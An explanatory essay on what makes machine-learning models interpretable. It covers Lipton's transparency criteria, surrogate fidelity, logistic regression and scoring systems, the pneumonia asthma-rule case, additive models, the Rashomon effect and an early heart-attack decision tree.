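# Why logistic regression, decision trees and Bayesian networks count as interpretable, and how far simplified copies of deep networks do

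## Three criteria for an interpretable model

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns an input into an output. Logistic regression, decision trees and Bayesian networks have long been considered interpretable, or "transparent". Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and a Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Deep neural networks, the large models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, are often called black boxes. To study a black box, researchers sometimes build a simpler model that imitates it and examine that model instead.

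People usually call a model transparent because it has three properties: it is compact, each of its parts has an explanation, and there is a clear procedure for producing its output. A model can have some of these properties without the others, and people have meant different things by them.

### What a trained model is

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning. A developer starts with examples that each pair input variables, such as a patient's age and weight, with a known output, such as the patient's blood pressure. The developer also chooses a form of model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A learning algorithm then changes the parameters until the model's outputs are close to the known ones. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model is a function from inputs to a prediction.

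Suppose, to invent a case, that training produced this formula:

$$\text{blood pressure} = 90 + 0.5 \times \text{age} + 0.2 \times \text{weight in kg}$$

The parameters are 90, 0.5 and 0.2. For a 60-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms, the output is 90 + 30 + 16, or 136. The philosopher Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, points out that one might want to understand several things about such a model: how training arrived at it, which function the finished model computes, and the inner workings by which it computes that function. The function and the inner workings are almost the same thing in the blood-pressure formula, but not in a neural network.

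A neural network consists of small computing units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and the next layer takes it as an input. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network in Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons:

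$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

If x is −3, the first neuron has an activation of 0 and the second an activation of 3, so the output is 3. This network is fully transparent, but networks become opaque as they grow. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attributed deep networks' reputation as black boxes to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Language models now have billions of parameters.

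Those language models are mostly transformers, a kind of neural network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). The tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) explains that a transformer predicts the next token from the ones so far by giving each candidate a probability. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, so the list for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are ordinary networks of neurons and weights that work on each position separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

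### Where the criteria come from

Each criterion has a one-line test.

- Compactness: can a person take in the whole model, or at least the part of it that one prediction uses?
- Decomposability: does every input variable, parameter and calculation have an explanation of its own?
- Clear output procedure: can a person state the steps from input to output, and follow them?

All three criteria come from a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished three possible meanings of "transparent", which apply to the model as a whole, its individual components, and the algorithm that trained it.

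Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Whether a model meets this criterion depends more on its size than on its type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who adopted Lipton's scheme, count a neural network with a single neuron as simulatable but exclude a system of simple rules if it has too many of them. A model must be compact for a person to do the calculations by hand, but the person also has to know what to do at each step.

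A model is decomposable, in Lipton's sense, if each of its components has a meaning the reader can understand. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a weight in a linear model for the strength of the association between an input and the output. The inputs must also mean something to the reader, so a compact model isn't necessarily decomposable. If "age" in the blood-pressure formula were replaced with "component 7 of the processed signal", the arithmetic would be just as easy, but nobody could say what the 0.5 meant.

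The third notion, algorithmic transparency, has changed meaning since 2016. Lipton applied it to the training algorithm, not to how the finished model processes an input. For a linear model, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface (how the model's error varies with its parameters) and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a new dataset. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

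Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept the name "algorithmic transparency" but used it for the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output. Their example is still Lipton's error surface, which fits the old definition much better than the new one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, uses only the later meaning. It defines a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematics that leads from input to output is fully open to inspection. One of its examples is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts from the most similar stored cases. The criterion of a clear output procedure follows this later meaning.

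A model can be transparent in one of these senses but not the other. Someone could train Olah's two-neuron network by the usual trial and error, with no proof in advance that it would succeed, and it would still be perfectly clear how the finished network produces its output. Support vector machines, which classify a new case by weighing it against selected training cases, have no false solutions to get stuck in during training, yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list them among the models that reach no level of transparency.

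That survey also treats the three notions as nested levels, so every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. Linear and logistic regression, decision trees and Bayesian models can be simulatable, but they drop to lower levels as they grow. A small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated variables is only algorithmically transparent. The survey lists multi-layer neural networks and large collections of trees as meeting none of the three criteria. The nesting holds only because the survey requires simulatable models to have readable inputs. Under Lipton's definitions, a short formula with anonymous inputs would be simulatable but not decomposable, so it seems safer to assess each criterion separately.

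Billa and colleagues assign each method the one criterion that suits it best: decomposability for logistic regression, simulatability for decision trees, and algorithmic transparency for naive Bayes, a very simple Bayesian network. To keep the trees simulatable, they allow at most six questions between the top of an ordinary tree and any answer, which limits the whole tree to 63 questions.

### The size of a model and the work of one prediction

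A person using a balanced decision tree with 63 questions answers only six of them for any one case. For this reason, Lipton distinguished two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. A tree with ten questions on every path contains 1,023 questions in total, and a tree with twenty on every path contains more than a million. A linear model with a thousand inputs, by contrast, uses all thousand weights for each prediction, except those whose input is zero.

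The relevant count depends on what the reader wants to know. A patient asking about one decision needs the twenty questions on one path, while an auditor checking whether the tree ever treats two groups differently may need the million questions in the whole tree.

Lipton admits that what counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but argues that human minds are limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Some models are too big by any reasonable standard. Lipton therefore concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton's 2015 essay for KDnuggets, had already raised this doubt about large linear classifiers of the kind companies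 use.

Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, such as the readings from a hospital monitor. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to come near the same accuracy, and these can be hard to explain. A developer who picks the linear model for its transparency may therefore gain a training process with known properties but lose decomposability.

### Following the steps

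A deep network is an awkward case for the third criterion. Anyone who has the weights could, with enough patience, write down every step of its computation, since each step is a multiplication, an addition or a simple function such as a ReLU. If writing down the steps were enough to meet the criterion, every network would meet it.

The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposes a stricter test, in which a person studies the algorithm for a few hours and must then run it using only a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that samples many possible continuations and favours the moves that do well, passes because someone who has learnt the method knows what to do next, though the calculation might take a very long time. A large network fails because, without the exact weights, the person has no idea why it decides as it does.

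One reader of the post objected that a large decision tree fails too, since nobody could remember all its questions. The author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. Another reader suggested that a person with the training data could retrain the network on paper. The author replied that this would show that the training procedure is transparent, but not that the model is. Lipton's third notion differs from the later one in the same way.

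The post also claims that a model people can simulate must perform at human level or below. This doesn't follow because, as a commenter observed, training might produce a very simple rule that nobody had thought of, which people could then apply.

Even a model that someone can run from memory may be hard to predict. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Lorenz system, three short equations from weather research. The equations are completely open, but their behaviour is so intricate that reading them gives little idea of what will happen next. The three criteria concern how a model produces its output, so a model can meet them even if nobody can foresee that output without doing the calculation.

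### Explanations after the fact

Everything so far concerns a model's own structure. Lipton distinguishes this from post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and doesn't come from that structure. It may be a written justification, an image with its influential parts highlighted, or a list of similar past cases. People also explain their decisions this way. Nobody can trace a decision through the neurons of a brain, and the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that produces the explanation.

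A post-hoc explanation lets a developer keep an accurate black box and still give users some account of its decisions, but that account may be untrue. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, learns to put the strategy into words. The words may sound right whether or not they describe what the first model is doing. Admissions officers have likewise credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" where the real pattern was racial or gender discrimination. Billa and colleagues note that a post-hoc method approximates the model, whereas the explanation of an intrinsically interpretable model is the model's own logic. This is partly why Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), would rather do without the black box.

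An exact explanation of a model can still mislead people about the world. Lipton notes that in a linear model predicting the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The likely reason is that frail people get more vaccinations and more flu, so vaccination becomes a proxy for frailty in a model that doesn't measure it. Lipton takes this as a warning against trusting decomposability too readily. Räz answers that the example concerns understanding something with a model, not understanding the model itself. This distinction seems right, because the positive weight correctly describes how the model computes its output. But when a model's parts look so easy to read, people can easily mistake that weight for the effect of the vaccine.

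### Surrogates, fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list explanation by simplification as a post-hoc method. Researchers build a new, less complex model that behaves like the trained one. In interpretability, this new model is called a surrogate, and people can study it in place of the more complex one. Engineers also use the word for a fast stand-in for a slow computer simulation, but Palar and colleagues note that such a stand-in can itself be a black box.

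Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the original network. If the two agree on 90 of 100 test cases, fidelity on those 100 cases is 90 percent, and the surrogate misrepresents the network on the other ten. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats the network's mistakes. The simplicity that makes a surrogate readable also limits what it can copy. Palar and colleagues warn that a simple surrogate for a strongly non-linear model may misrepresent it.

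A surrogate can also match a network's outputs without computing them the same way. Olah's network computes an absolute value with two ReLU neurons. A surrogate that squared the input and took the positive square root would give the same answer for every input, so it would have perfect fidelity, but every step in between would be wrong. Olah makes the point with sorting algorithms, which put the same list in the same order using different steps, and calls the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which a surrogate's internal steps match those of the original.

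A difference in mechanism can matter even to someone who only wants to know the output, because a different mechanism may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A table that lists the absolute value of every whole number from −100 to 100 matches the network on all of those numbers but has no entry for −2.5. Testing only on those numbers would never reveal the gap. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a related problem in one popular kind of surrogate, which can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The outputs still match, but the surrogate no longer shows the real sequence.

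A surrogate can therefore meet all three criteria, being compact and decomposable with a clear output procedure, and still be wrong about the network. The criteria assess only the surrogate itself. Checking its fidelity (whether its outputs match the network's) and its mechanistic faithfulness (whether it computes them in the same way) requires comparing it with the network.

### Whether "interpretability" has a meaning

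With so many distinctions, "interpretable" may not have a definite meaning. Lipton wrote in 2016 that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". He thought the literature suggested the second.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. If so, nobody can check whether a technical property such as small size captures the concept, because there is no adequate account of it to check against. Krishnan adds that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination. A bank, for example, might show that its model treats two groups alike by testing the model's outputs, without interpreting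 the model.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) attribute the confusion to people using "explanation", "understanding" and "interpretation" interchangeably. They argue that even a huge network is explainable, because a longer and more complicated explanation is still an explanation, though it is harder to understand. Interpretation means turning one explanation into another that people understand better. This account fits a deep network whose every multiplication is recorded but whose behaviour still baffles everyone. They agree with Krishnan that there are other ways to deal with opaque systems, but don't see this as a reason to give up on defining interpretability.

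Räz answers the complaint about meaning more directly. Räz argues that interpretability varies between kinds of model (linear models and decision trees, on this account, are understandable in two different ways), but that one can say clearly what it amounts to for a given kind. Räz compares this to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods, but this doesn't make "proof" ill-defined because people can check each proof when they see it. Räz also treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model grows, as the effect of a single input becomes less linear, and as inputs interact in more complicated ways. Deep networks do badly on all four counts. Räz doubts that the four combine into a single score.

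The disagreement with Lipton is smaller than it looks, since Lipton himself proposed that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first fix a specific definition. Räz's reply does little to answer Krishnan's other argument, because a clear meaning for the word doesn't show that a bank needs an interpretable model. The reply also makes comparisons between families of models doubtful. In their 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues found no objective way to compare interpretability across families, so they ranked their sixteen methods on accuracy and training time. They called one model more interpretable than another only within a family, as when one tree had fewer branches than the next.

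## Logistic regression and additive models for pneumonia risk

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will die of pneumonia or a borrower will default. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has trained its credit models with logistic regression and given interpretability as a reason.

### From inputs to a probability

The model forms a weighted total, z, in the same way as the blood-pressure formula, and puts it through the logistic function:

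$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant is b₀, the weights (or coefficients) are b₁ to bₙ, e is about 2.718, and p is the predicted probability.

Take an invented model for the risk that a patient with pneumonia dies. The constant is −6. Each year of age adds 0.04, cancer adds 1.0, and breathing more than 30 times a minute adds 0.8. For a 75-year-old with cancer who is breathing fast:

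$$z = -6 + (0.04 \times 75) + 1.0 + 0.8 = -1.2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.2}} \approx 0.23$$

The predicted risk of death is 23%.

The weights are easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 23% means odds of 0.23 to 0.77, or about 0.30. The total z is the natural logarithm of the odds, so statisticians call it the log-odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so cancer's weight of 1.0 multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. This multiplier is called the odds ratio. For age, it is 1.04 for one year and 1.49 for ten.

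The odds ratio for cancer is larger than the ratio of risks, though the two are easy to confuse. Without cancer, the same patient would have log-odds of −2.2 and a risk of 10%. Cancer multiplies this patient's odds by 2.7 and the risk by 2.3. For a patient whose risk without cancer was 50%, the same odds ratio would multiply the risk by less than 1.5.

Effects therefore add up in log-odds but not in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds has a very different result depending on where the patient starts:

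| Risk before | Risk after adding 1 to the log-odds | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

No single number of percentage points describes what cancer does in this model.

### How well it meets the criteria

The invented model does well on all three criteria. It is compact because it consists of four numbers. It is decomposable because each weight can be explained in one sentence, such as "if nothing else changes, cancer adds 1 to the log-odds." Computing its output means multiplying, adding, and converting the log-odds to a probability.

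Räz points out that a linear model also behaves the same way everywhere, so an extra year of age changes every patient's total by the same amount. In logistic regression, this holds for the log-odds but not for the probability, which is what doctors and patients care about. The explanation of a weight is exact, but it is in log-odds, which few people have a feel for.

Compactness is the first property a model loses as the number of inputs grows. A common remedy is the lasso, a training method that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, lasso models had fewer non-zero weights than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy.

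A linear model can lose its decomposability when its inputs are engineered, but some reworking is harmless. If doctors divide age into ten bands, the model has ten weights for age instead of one, and every band still means something. If the developer feeds in the logarithm of one blood test result divided by the square of another, the weight has no explanation that a doctor would recognise. The procedure for computing the output also gets longer, because anyone following it from the patient's record must first rework the inputs.

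A subtler weakness is that an input's weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes, as the weight on vaccination does in Lipton's flu example. To take invented figures, suppose that 800 of 1,000 frail people get vaccinated but only 200 of 1,000 healthy people do. The vaccine lowers the flu rate from 30% to 20% among the frail and from 8% to 5% among the healthy. Altogether, 170 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 124 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only input would give it a weight of +0.37. Adding frailty as a second input would change that weight to about −0.5.

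Correlated inputs cause a similar problem even when nothing is missing. Blood levels of urea nitrogen and creatinine both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose that, after rescaling, the two levels are nearly equal in every patient. A model with weights of 1 and 0 on them then makes almost the same predictions as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. All three models fit the data about equally well, but a reader of the last one might conclude that high creatinine protects people.

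### Scoring systems

The most compact form of logistic regression is the scoring system, which has few inputs and only whole-number weights. The user adds up points and looks up the risk for the total. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* traces the idea back to at least 1928, when a criminologist's model of parole violation gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". That model is easy to calculate by hand, but "ne'er do well" has no clear meaning. Physicians have since developed hundreds of scoring systems.

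An obvious way to make one is to train a logistic regression and round the weights, but this tends to lose accuracy. In the invented pneumonia model, 1.0 and 0.8 would both round to 1, while the 0.04 for each year of age would round to 0, and the model would ignore age. A better method is to search for the best whole numbers directly:

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\right) + \lambda \times (\text{number of non-zero weights})$$

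The first part measures how badly the model fits the n training cases, where yᵢ is +1 if the outcome occurred in case i and −1 if it didn't. The second part adds a penalty of λ for every input the model uses, so the model should include an input only if it improves the fit by more than λ. Ten candidate inputs allow 21¹⁰ sets of weights, or about 17 trillion, which is too many to try. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Ustun and Rudin, rules out most of them mathematically and can find the best or nearly the best set within minutes if the number of inputs is moderate. One of its models predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release, using five inputs worth one point or minus one point each.

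More recently, in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short programs, some of which add up points for conditions such as being 65 or older. The language model then revised each program in response to the program's errors. The programs performed comparably to leading methods on several medical datasets, with the clearest gains where there were few patients or the outcome was rare. Anyone who reads code can inspect the finished program, although nobody can follow how the language model arrives at a rule.

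### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s in which being able to read a model mattered a great deal. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers compared models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the best neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On a second dataset, the network's lead was about 0.02.

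The project also tried a system that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

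Using a model with this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed could have killed people. If the invented model also had a weight of −0.5 for asthma, having asthma would lower the 75-year-old's predicted risk from 23% to 15%. A hospital that admitted only patients above 20% would then send the patient home. Lipton observes that using the model this way would take away the treatment that had made its prediction correct.

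Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better on them. Somebody with enough medical knowledge had to read the rule to see that it was wrong.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody could see. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment, for instance, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The project gave up its most accurate models and used readable ones such as logistic regression.

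The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it represented this as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive. They can't estimate from the data how large a positive weight should be, because the data include few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care. Setting the weight to zero after training leaves the other weights unchanged, but if the researchers remove asthma from the data and train again, correlated inputs such as wheezing may take over part of its effect, and the same mistake could return where it is harder to notice.

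The case is strong evidence that decomposability is useful, since it let people find and correct the fault. It is weaker evidence against neural networks, because Caruana and colleagues infer what the networks had learned without reporting a test.

### Curves in place of weights

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a more flexible kind of model. Risk rarely follows a straight line. Both a very low and a very high body temperature are dangerous, for instance, and no single weight on temperature can express that. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

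$$f(x) = a + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here f(x) is the log-odds, a is a constant, and each curve turns the value of one input into a number of points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and included 46 inputs for each patient, such as age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They built each curve from many small decision trees. They also added ten pairwise terms, which give points for combinations of two inputs and appear as coloured maps, bringing the total to 56 terms.

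The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to 50, reaches zero at around 70, and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 to the log-odds. The average log-odds are about −2.2, so if nothing else contributes, an 86-year-old with such a fever has log-odds of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

The model is still decomposable because its terms are only added together. Without the pairwise terms, an increase in age from 70 to 86 adds the same 0.35 whatever the patient's temperature, so a doctor can read the age curve on its own. Pairwise terms weaken this a little. The map for age and cancer, for example, shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, so a doctor needs both the curve and the map to understand the effect of age.

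The larger loss is in compactness, because each input now has a whole curve instead of one number, and the curve's details may or may not mean anything. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and its effect on activity or insurance. The second might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an accident of training. They also warn that the curves, like weights, can change when a developer adds or removes inputs and retrains the model.

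The new model again learned that asthma lowers risk. Its curves also showed a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because these patients also get earlier and more intensive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had used readable models but noticed neither of these two patterns, so readability lets people find such faults but doesn't guarantee that they will. The heart rate curve had an odd gap, which revealed a fault in the data. The records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

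In a second, much larger test, the model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 inputs and was trained on records from almost 200,000 patients. The model had 4,456 terms, far too many to read, so the researchers looked at the terms that contributed most to individual predictions. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the total number of hospital stays and the numbers in the last twelve, six and three months. The next two came from an antibiotic and a heart drug.

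These lists are plausible but less complete than they look. Going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 5 in the log-odds, and the patient's six largest terms supply only about 1.5 of that. The rest comes from terms that aren't on the list. The four counts of hospital stays also overlap, so none of their curves shows the effect of hospital stays as a whole. Even the researchers got the units wrong when they wrote that another patient's six terms, worth more than 1.5, triple the odds. An increase of 1.5 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

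The additive models did well on accuracy:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and boosted trees are opaque because they combine large numbers of decision trees. A random forest averages its trees, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The additive model with pairwise terms beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with boosting on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but if the 1990s network really led logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, it would have matched or slightly beaten the best additive model.

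### The price in accuracy

Those results suggest that transparent models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones, at least if they can fit curved relationships. A 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues supports the need for that flexibility. It covered 137 regression datasets, which involve predicting a quantity, and 79 classification datasets, which involve choosing between two categories. In regression, the most accurate method was the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model closely related to the 2015 pneumonia model. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom and did worst where the relationships in the data were far from linear. In classification, the Explainable Boosting Machine was slightly ahead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods performed similarly. Plain logistic regression may therefore be almost as accurate as more elaborate transparent models on yes-or-no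 questions. However, all sixteen methods were transparent, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by avoiding black boxes.

In 2018, FICO launched a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults from 23 inputs and then to explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the same data. Logistic regression classified 73.1% of cases correctly, boosted trees 72.3%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and a two-layer additive model 73.8%. The scores varied by about two percentage points between test runs, so these differences mean very little.

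Additive models fail on some problems. Suppose two drugs each help when taken alone but cancel each other out when taken together. In an additive model, the scores for "neither drug" and "both drugs" must have the same sum as the scores for "only the first" and "only the second", so the model can't score both single-drug cases above both of the others. Adding a pairwise term solves this, but pairwise terms can't capture an effect that depends on three drugs together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy where such high-order interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (rows of cases and columns of inputs), particularly when the dataset is small.

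Recent neural networks have raised the accuracy that a transparent model has to match. For years boosted trees were the strongest method on tabular data, so a transparent model that matched them could claim to sacrifice no accuracy. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested TabPFN-3, a network pretrained on a broad range of tables, against CatBoost, the strongest of the conventional methods. The network had the higher AUC on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets and also did better on 6 of 7 datasets about how much lenders lose when a borrower defaults. These counts don't show how large the differences were, but so consistent a pattern is unlikely to be chance. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how such networks reach their predictions. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a different network for tabular data, which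 beat established transparent models on nearly every dataset in its tests and tied with logistic regression on one.

### Many equally good models

Rudin has a general explanation for why simple models are so often about as accurate as complex ones. Many datasets allow a large number of different models with almost the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is the collection of models, within some broad class, whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If that set is large and varied, it is likely to include a simple model.

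Semenova, Rudin and Parr turned this intuition into a proof in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). The proof treats models that behave alike as close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. Any ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set must then contain a simple model. If the balls' centres are at least 2δ apart, the set has at least as many simple models as the maximum number of balls that fit, and more balls fit in a larger set.

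Noise in the outcomes is one reason such sets become large. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model given only the records can tell them apart. This limits accuracy, and many models can get close to the limit. Noise also makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, which pushes developers towards simpler ones. Measuring the set directly is hard, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well, the set is probably large. The FICO results fit this description.

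The proof depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model always lies nearby. Rudin and colleagues defend this assumption for decision trees, because a single deeper tree can reproduce any boosted collection of trees, and shallow trees often approximate deep ones well. The drug example shows that the assumption can fail for additive models. Even when a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find, as with scoring systems.

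"Simple" models include more than logistic regression. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that straight lines are often too crude, and reports knowing of no healthcare or criminal-justice model in which risk should change linearly with age. Rudin instead has in mind additive models and carefully optimised decision trees that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. This agrees with the benchmark's regression results, where additive models performed best and linear ones trailed.

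The same effect limits what anyone can learn about the world from a transparent model. Rudin and colleagues shuffled one input at a time in the FICO data and measured how much each model's error grew. Shuffling the share of available credit in use increased the error of logistic regression by 23% but did not change the additive model's error. Boosted trees relied most on an external risk estimate. Someone who read the logistic regression would learn exactly how that model works, but would be wrong to conclude that every good model needs the same input.

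Rudin writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and can't. Loan default is a noisy problem, and the TabPFN-3 results are hard to reconcile with so strong a claim. They don't necessarily refute the argument, though, because a simple model could lose narrowly on every dataset and still fall within the chosen margin. Whether that margin is acceptable depends on the consequences of an extra error. A lender with millions of customers may care about a difference that a small clinic wouldn't notice.

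Nobody has shown that the argument holds for images and language, where enormous neural networks dominate. The correct answer in these fields is usually fixed, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* offers a partial alternative for images, a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. It was about as accurate as the black boxes it was built from. Its last step is a weighted sum, much as in logistic regression, but the sum combines similarity scores from a deep network, which are no easier to explain than before.

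## A decision tree for heart-attack patients

To get a prediction from a decision tree, a user answers a series of yes-or-no questions instead of adding anything up. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which contains the prediction.

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 patients after a heart attack and recorded 19 variables for each, such as age and blood pressure. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, they wanted a simple test to identify new patients at risk of dying within 30 days. Leo Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect, built a well-known early decision tree for this purpose with Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. Their 1984 book, *Classification and Regression Trees*, describes the method.

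The tree has only three questions, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, reproduce:

1. Did the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) stay above 91 for the first 24 hours? If not, the patient is at high risk.
2. If it did, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat? With it the risk is high, and without it the risk is low.

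Suppose a hypothetical patient is 70, has sinus tachycardia, and had a lowest reading of 110. The answer to all three of the tree's questions is yes, so the patient is at high risk. A doctor can work this out without a calculator and, after seeing the tree once or twice, from memory.

Todd and Gigerenzer report that the tree classified patients more accurately than some rather complex statistical methods. The American Mathematical Society's column calls it more accurate than any other known test, which is a strong claim to base on 215 patients. The tree uses three of the 19 variables and only part of the information in those. For example, the second question does not distinguish a 63-year-old from a 90-year-old.

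Todd and Gigerenzer also argue that asking so few questions lets a doctor start treatment sooner. This is only partly true, because the first question is about the patient's lowest blood pressure over 24 hours. A single reading of 91 or less answers that question immediately, but a doctor cannot use the tree to classify a patient as low-risk until the 24 hours are over.

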